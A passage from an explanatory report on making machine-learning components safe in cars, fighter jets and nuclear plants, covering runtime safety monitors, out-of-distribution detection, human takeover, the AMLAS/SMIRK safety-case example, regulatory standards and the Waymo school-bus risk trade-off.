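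For more complicated machines, there may be no formula for the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state many times a second, and switch to it when the simulated manoeuvre only just succeeds. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

If the monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the car is just inside the safe set, the controller may immediately drive it out again, and the brakes will jerk on and off. Keeping the fallback active until the danger has clearly passed avoids this but lengthens the interruption.

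### Safe and still useful

Adelard asks for a monitor that leaves the system both safe and effective, because a monitor that never let a car move would prevent it from causing crashes but also make it useless. Adelard describes three regions of operation. In the safe region, the system causes no hazard. In the effective region, which the supplier establishes by specification and testing, the system does its job. The operational envelope, where people intend to use the system, should lie inside both, and monitors should intervene when the system is leaving either the safe or the effective region. Adelard concedes that real effective regions have no sharp boundary and may contain isolated failures, because a learned algorithm can do well on two similar inputs and badly on one between them.

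Its architecture has monitors in three places. Environment monitors check that the inputs and surroundings are within the operational design domain. Health monitors check the algorithm's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Behaviour monitors check the outputs against fixed limits, as the braking rule does. For some tasks, a behaviour monitor can test a whole plan on a simulated copy of the plant before the plan is used. The algorithm may then fail often without causing harm, provided the check reliably rejects bad plans.

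Fighter pilots have used a similar monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It watches a human pilot instead of a learned controller. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions can reasonably come last because pilots may turn off a system that interferes, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible.

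### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

An engineer can calculate physical limits for distance and speed, but not for the content of camera images. Developers of an environment monitor for a camera therefore usually build a detector that scores how different each image is from the training data. One method measures how far the network's internal values for the image are from its values for the nearest training images. A score above a threshold triggers an alarm.

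Developers can set the threshold by running the detector on familiar images and choosing what share of them may trigger a false alarm. Suppose a car encounters pedestrians 100,000 times, and 1,000 of those encounters are unlike anything in the training data.

| Threshold | False alarms (99,000 familiar encounters) | Detected (1,000 unfamiliar encounters) | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
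| Low | 4,950 | 950 | 16% |
| Medium | 990 | 800 | 45% |
| High | 99 | 500 | 83% |

The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. Thousands of false alarms may be tolerable if the car merely slows down, but not if it stops in traffic. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which must almost never give a false alarm, with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does almost no harm.

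Misses are harder to measure than false alarms. Developers have plenty of familiar images for counting false alarms, but to count misses they need unfamiliar ones, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of. For example, a detector that reliably flags snow as unfamiliar may not flag a new type of mobility scooter.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because a network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. For example, a network that relies on the stripes of zebra crossings to detect people may miss a person on a plain road. This kind of detector also doesn't pick up a change in the mix of familiar cases, such as a move from mostly day to mostly night driving.

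According to Adelard's 2026 review, current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs all assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in service, and some reduce the accuracy of the algorithm they monitor. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these methods. It recommends making the algorithm more robust and using the hazard analysis to work out what an undetected unfamiliar input could do. The 2025 ODP-Bench results on predicting accuracy in new conditions are also grounds for caution. Where detection is too hard, engineers can sometimes control the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and a light meter so that a plant's cameras always have enough light.

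Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Adelard says that nobody should treat a network's score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations, so a score of 0.98 should not be read as a 98 per cent chance of being right. The score comes from the same network whose errors it is supposed to reveal. Developers can check on test data how often answers with a score of 0.98 are right, but the result may not hold in new conditions, which is when the monitor matters most.

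### Checking what the camera missed

Perception is the hardest thing to monitor, because no simple program can check whether the network has identified every pedestrian correctly. Monitors usually check something easier instead. For example, a monitor may not need to recognise a pedestrian if it can determine that something solid is in the way.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor uses conventional geometry to find obstacles. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. The range of this guarantee limits the car's speed. If detection is guaranteed only within 50 metres, the braking rule above allows about 23 metres per second (52 mph) on a dry road and 19 (42 mph) on a wet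 one.

One experiment in the CARLA simulator made a learned driving model ignore a parked obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the monitor and never hit it with the monitor. The sample is small, but the runs mainly illustrate a guarantee that is based on geometry.

A second experiment put the obstacle beside the lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished every run without a monitor but only one in ten with the basic monitor, which kept braking for an obstacle the car would have passed. Adelard would call this safe but not effective. When Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor the learned model's estimate of the lane's position, the car finished seven runs in ten.

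Using a learned output inside the monitor is risky, and safety standards normally forbid it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor must not use anything that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both. They allow the lane estimate because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. This independence is weak, since a dirty camera could spoil both outputs at once. If the lane estimate then wrongly placed an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor might not brake. They accept that their guarantee does not cover cases where lane detection and obstacle detection both fail.

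A monitor may miss the same things as the algorithm it checks. Suppose the network and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If a tenth of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as heavy spray, both miss at least one obstacle in 10,000. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry's established defence against shared software faults is diversity of design. Lidar and geometry provide some diversity, but the driving model in this experiment also used lidar, and the guarantee assumes that no sensor fails.

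It also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, which leaves out a pedestrian crossing the road. And it covers only the existence of obstacles. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may have a clear lane the whole way, so a monitor that checks for solid objects would not stop it.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is the clearest demonstration of run-time limits on a full-sized machine. Its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

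In December 2022 learned agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights, some in mock combat against simulated opponents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base reported that by September 2023 there had been 21 flights and the teams had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That pace would be hard to reconcile with conventional certification. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every test still counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

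The last of these flights included dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. Even if no takeover was needed on any of the 21 flights, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights need one. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not disclose how often the agents won, but winning has little to do with whether the limits worked.

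Later flights made the task more realistic. In 2025 at least five agents practised evading simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that one of them, to turn left, banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Limits on the aircraft's state don't prevent strange manoeuvres within those limits. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed jet 27 times. A parallel programme tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

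The safety trips interrupt a flight abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the same aircraft, which blends the pilot's command $u_{\text{pilot}}$ with a safe manoeuvre $u_{\text{safe}}$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $h$ measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe set, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the monitor takes over. $\lambda$ rises from almost 0 far from the edge, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the edge, where the monitor has full control.

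In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and the aircraft passed all 14 test points. It stayed between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, although it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. It exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g because the monitor's model of the aircraft was simpler than the aircraft, but the researchers still counted these tests as successes. A wider margin would fix the overshoot, which shows that the mathematical guarantee for the model applied only approximately to the jet. No learned agent flew in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a related monitor with a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

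These monitors use altitude, speed and acceleration, which instruments measure directly, so they never have to interpret a scene. Their success is good evidence that engineers can contain a learned controller when the hazard is a measurable quantity, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when the machine first has to recognise the hazard.

### When stopping is the hazard

A car can brake to a halt as a fallback, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so designers may have it circle in a safe area instead. Even a good manoeuvre can be dangerous at the wrong time. For example, Auto GCAS must not pull up during a landing or mid-air refuelling.

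Cars have the same problem, though less obviously. Robotaxis have blocked fire crews by stopping, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over.

Designers can provide several fallbacks. An air-to-air collision-avoidance system related to Auto GCAS evaluates nine manoeuvres, and a car could choose between stopping in its lane, pulling over and continuing slowly. But the choice depends on accurate perception of the surroundings, which may have just failed. In city traffic, the fallback is often only the least dangerous option available, so a safety case should treat it as a source of risk in its own right.

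### People as the last safeguard

When a learned algorithm does a task that no conventional program can do, the system has no conventional backup to switch to. Adelard expects that most such systems will hand over to a person. It distinguishes systems that act only on request, systems whose key decisions a person must approve, and systems that a person supervises and can interrupt. It considers approval the most realistic option for nuclear sites, but waiting for approval would take too long when a car needs to brake.

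A driver supervising a car is often too slow as well. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. The monitor would have to raise the alarm about 140 metres from the obstacle instead of 39, and at that distance it would give many more false alarms.

Even an alert supervisor may have only seconds to act. In one well-recorded flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed quickly and called for a recovery at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the average rate of descent, those three calls took about four seconds. The student could not respond, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the third call came.

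Human supervisors of learned systems have failed in different ways. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, while Waymo's remote helper answered in time but gave the wrong answer. The X-62A's safety pilots did not fail in these ways, but they were specialists on short flights who expected trouble, so their record is a poor guide to how a commuter would perform. These cases do not provide a failure rate for human takeover, but a manufacturer that relies on supervisors could measure one by staging unannounced failures in a simulator. By the zero-failure rule, about 300 independent trials without a late or wrong response would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent.

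The measurement would have to include people who have used the system for months. If an algorithm needs help once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it full time will face about two real emergencies a year, and may reasonably come to expect none. Adelard warns that trust built on easy cases can persist when the inputs become harder, and that too many false alarms reduce trust, so that operators ignore a real one. It also wants operators to be able to do the task themselves, although one reason for buying such a system may be to employ less skilled staff.

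## How the evidence is combined in a safety case

By the time a car with a learned pedestrian detector is ready for sale, its manufacturer may have proofs about the braking rule, test results for the detector, experiments on shortcuts and a monitor that can override the software. None of these alone shows that the car is acceptably safe, so engineers combine them in a written argument for that conclusion, called a safety case.

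### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". No single test can support it, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can attach evidence to each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the narrower claims, and those claims to the broad one. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions.

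An assumption is something the argument needs but does not support. If a detector finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set, that result supports a claim about its performance on the road only if the test images resemble what it will see there. The risk from assumptions accumulates. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent.

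### AMLAS on a pedestrian detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The method has six stages, each with an argument template that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

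*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a full worked example of a safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, on empty country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects detections unlike the training data, and hand-written rules reject impossible ones, such as flying pedestrians. If a detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

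| AMLAS stage | Claim about SMIRK | Main evidence | Assumption the argument rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector's safety requirements cover its part in the hazards | Hazard analysis workshop | The workshop identified the important hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Numerical targets express those safety requirements | Expert inspection, simulation | Targets taken from earlier work suit this car |
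| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Statistics on the images, code review | The simulated objects are varied enough |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the network suitably | Development log, internal tests | The score used to choose a network favours safe ones |
| 5. Verification | The detector meets its targets on new images | Tests on 208,884 separate images | Good averages mean good results for every group |
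| 6. Deployment | The detector still works as part of the whole car | 38 simulated scenarios, plus variations | The scenarios represent actual use |

At the first stage, the workshop identified two hazards, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). It rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, which assumes that the driver is attentive.

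The second stage turns safety requirements into numerical targets. SMIRK's detector must find 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres. It may produce false detections in at most 0.1 per cent of images. The 93 per cent target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked in their simulations, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injury.

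Paterson and colleagues outline such a derivation for a stop sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. If a car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one in 100,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 20,000. The engineers then work out how many images of each sign the detector can get wrong. In the worked example, the final requirement applies to a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. A good result on one can offset a bad result on another, so the engineers also have to show that the chosen score satisfies the separate requirement for each.

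Data completeness, part of the third stage, is hard to achieve even for stop signs. Paterson and colleagues list six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. They ask for images of every viable combination out of the 1,728 possible. Where real images are scarce, developers may add synthetic ones, but the argument then depends on how realistic those are. All of SMIRK's images came from a simulator, which labels them perfectly. But the objects that were not pedestrians were geometric shapes such as cones and pyramids, so the tests provide very little evidence about ghost braking for a deer or a road sign.

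At the fourth stage, the developers record why they chose a network and test it on data they set aside. SMIRK's network produced false detections in 0.42 per cent of these images, over four times the limit. Adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 0.012 per cent, while misses within 50 metres rose only from 0.28 to 0.31 per cent. The network fails the requirement on its own, so the claim about ghost braking depends on the anomaly detector.

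The fifth stage repeats the tests on data not used in development. Paterson and colleagues want the people who collect these data to look for realistic cases that might make the model fail. They also suggest formal verification where it is feasible, for example to prove that a given amount of simulated fog never changes the detector's output on the images tested. Such a proof supports a claim about performance on the road only if someone shows that real fog is no worse than the simulated fog. SMIRK's verification used only tests. False detections stayed low, but this time the anomaly detector raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. This was still below the 7 per cent limit, but the internal tests had not indicated such a large increase.

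At the last stage, engineers put the model into the complete system, check every assumption about the hardware, and plan how to monitor those assumptions in service. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had barely slowed when it hit them. Borg and colleagues counted both tests as passes because the requirement was to start braking. A requirement to avoid or soften the collision would have led someone to ask whether 4 seconds' warning, or the radar's range, was enough.

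### Whether safety cases find defects

Critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

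SMIRK's developers held formal inspections, in which reviewers read the specifications separately and then compared their findings. The reviewers noticed that two requirements were missing, one for the detector to work whatever a pedestrian's size and one for it to work whatever their appearance. The developers also used the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many problems remained. For example, if one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This method assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, so it tends to underestimate the number of obscure ones.

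The published results contain problems that are not reflected in the conclusion that the detector meets every requirement. During verification, the anomaly detector rejected 2,762 pedestrians whom the network had correctly detected, all of them within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were men, although men made up only a third of the pedestrians in the verification data. If the proportion was the same at close range, the system missed nearly 9 per cent of men within 50 metres, which is above the limit of 7 per cent for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues examine children as the most troublesome group, and children account for most of the errors at long range. At close range, however, the anomaly detector made the system much worse at detecting men and hardly affected its results for women.

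The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3 per cent. The system's result was 2.3 per cent, so it meets the table's limit but not the written requirement.

Outsiders can find these problems only because SMIRK's developers published their counts in unusual detail. The safety case had produced the right evidence, but its argument relied on averages and nobody compared the groups closely enough. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, people left much of the work undone. These two examples can't be used to estimate how often safety cases find defects, because one is a research project and the other became famous through a disaster. A better test would be to plant known defects in a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to search for reasons the design is unsafe, and compare how many defects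 each set of teams finds.

### Repairing the argument

Judged against the "4+1" principles for conventional software, the SMIRK case is strongest on testing against requirements. It is weaker on preserving the intent of those requirements, as the two collisions show, and on looking for hazards that the design introduces. For example, the anomaly detector was meant to prevent ghost braking, but it created a new way for the system to miss pedestrians.

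Burton and colleagues examine what causes uncertainty in arguments of this kind. Their proposed remedies include causal models, an explicit treatment of uncertainty and repeated review. Each could have helped with SMIRK:

- A causal model sets out what leads to what. Here, unfamiliar clothing might raise the anomaly score, which would cause the system to reject a correct detection and fail to brake. An engineer who had drawn this chain would have had a reason to count rejections by type of pedestrian.
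- Explicit uncertainty means stating how much a result supports. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes would only support a claim that the system fails to brake in at most 11 per cent of them. The developers chose the scenarios to cover pairs of conditions, so they do not support even that figure.
- Repeated review means reopening the argument when new information arrives. Paterson and colleagues mention a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revise their hazard analysis after deployment. The tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a danger that nobody had listed during design.

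These remedies make gaps easier to see, but they don't provide the missing evidence. A causal model contains only the causes someone has thought of. Paterson and colleagues leave some basic questions about AMLAS open, including how to set precise safety targets for a learned model and how to justify the requirements for its data.

### Two legs in the nuclear industry

British nuclear regulators have long required two separate kinds of support for safety software, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first is production excellence, which means showing that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the final installation. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If one is stronger, ONR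 may expect less of the other, but both must be sound.

The legs also serve as checks on each other. If independent testers find many faults, the operator has to correct them, review the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent tests. Under this rule, the rise in SMIRK's misses from 0.31 to 3.2 per cent would at least have raised questions about how the developers had built and tested the anomaly detector, even though the result was within the limit.

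ONR also limits the reliability an operator may claim for a computer-based system. Without a robust justification, the operator may claim no better than about 3 failures in every 10 demands. With the best current techniques, the limit for a single system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. About 46,000 tests without a failure would demonstrate that rate with 99 per cent confidence, but ONR wants the case to rest mainly on analysis of the software, with statistical tests as support.

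Adelard considers both legs difficult for learned components. Development methods vary and change quickly, so there is little settled good practice against which to judge production excellence. Even if developers follow a good process, its later phases cannot reliably find and remove faults from earlier ones, whereas in conventional software they do. The second leg often consists only of testing the model from outside, and the model's output can change unexpectedly between two tested inputs. Adelard therefore doubts that, in many cases, any amount of testing could give the confidence that engineers expect to have in conventional software.

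That is too strong if taken literally, because the calculation behind the 46,000 tests makes no assumption about how the software works. It applies equally to a frozen network if the tests meet the conditions of the zero-failure rule. Engineers might meet these conditions for a network that classifies faults in a machine with a narrow, well-known range of inputs, but they can't for one that detects pedestrians on public roads, because nobody knows the full profile. Adelard is also right that tests alone would leave out the analysis that ONR wants as the main basis of the case. Its doubt is therefore better founded than any hope that methods such as those of Burton and colleagues will soon bring a camera-based network up to the standard of a conventional shutdown system.

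British operators must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, so Adelard still sees a place for learned components that lower the total risk, such as a robot that enters a contaminated area instead of a person. But operators will find the first leg hard to demonstrate until good practice is more settled. After a pilot project on AI, ONR and the Environment Agency reported little established good practice to use as a benchmark (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*). In a later seven-month trial, regulators and industry explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. ONR (2026) published the results in May 2026.

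### What other sectors require

Carmakers have relatively specific guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO must eventually replace with a full standard or withdraw. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from March 2023, requires a safety case and lists what the case must address. It sets no required level of safety, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

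ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in safety functions across industries. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

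In aviation, an authority approves the design before the aircraft enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The related industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft. Its first issue was to cover only models trained by supervised learning before release, which avoids the harder problem of assuring a model that continues to learn in flight.

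The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether this wording covers frozen networks, which are the most common case. For example, a frozen network that stops a robot arm when a person approaches learned its behaviour in training but does not change in service. If the phrase excludes frozen networks, some manufacturers may be able to assess such components themselves. That would be a poor way to separate dangerous components from safe ones, because a frozen network can miss everyone wearing a certain type of clothing just as easily as one that is still learning.

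The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, including some safety components in machinery. Under the Act as adopted, these requirements apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these requirements because they have their own approval laws.

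These texts differ mainly in who judges the safety argument and when. An aviation authority or a nuclear inspector can withhold approval until the argument is good enough. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls, so the public may see weaknesses in the argument only after the vehicle is on the road.

### Safer on average, but breaking the same rule

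Most of these texts do not specify how safe a learned system must be. One common answer for self-driving cars is that they should be safer than human drivers. Waymo's robotaxis appear to meet that criterion for injuries, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

The case for accepting such a fleet is that people's lives and injuries should count equally, whatever causes them. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 12 fewer injury crashes a week, if human drivers would otherwise have covered the same distance. The true number is lower, because many of the miles are empty trips that no human driver would make. By Waymo's account, the school bus incidents had injured nobody, and human drivers pass school buses too. A regulator that took the whole fleet off the road because of these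 incidents would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

Opponents can accept all of this and still object, because an average can hide a serious danger to a small group. Over 500 million miles, which Waymo would drive in about two and a half years, human drivers at the national rate would kill about five people. If robotaxis killed one child at a bus stop over the same distance and nobody else, their death rate would be 80 per cent lower. Few people would accept that death if the company knew the cause and could have prevented it. A child who sees a school bus's stop arm come out may also rely on it and cross without looking, so a car that ignores the arm is more dangerous than its general driving record suggests.

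The second argument is better for deciding what a company must do about a known hazard, and the first for deciding whether the fleet should operate at all. The British nuclear approach combines them. The overall risk must be tolerable, and even when a good average shows that it is, the operator must make any further reduction that is reasonably practicable.

The drawbacks of a precaution still matter. Suppose that pausing the cars during school bus hours in one city removed 2 per cent of the fleet's miles. By the calculation above, this would lead to at most about one more injury crash a month. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the cars are to hit a child, which nobody has measured. Routing the cars around school buses might provide most of the protection while removing far fewer miles, so it is harder to justify doing neither.

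Before release, a safety case can set a limit for injuries overall and separate limits for named hazards, such as passing a stopped school bus, and state what the company will do if its cars exceed one. For example, the company might commit to keeping its cars away from school bus routes after two confirmed violations in a month, until an independent reviewer accepts the correction. Engineers would then choose the threshold before anyone knows which violations will occur or how much a pause will cost.
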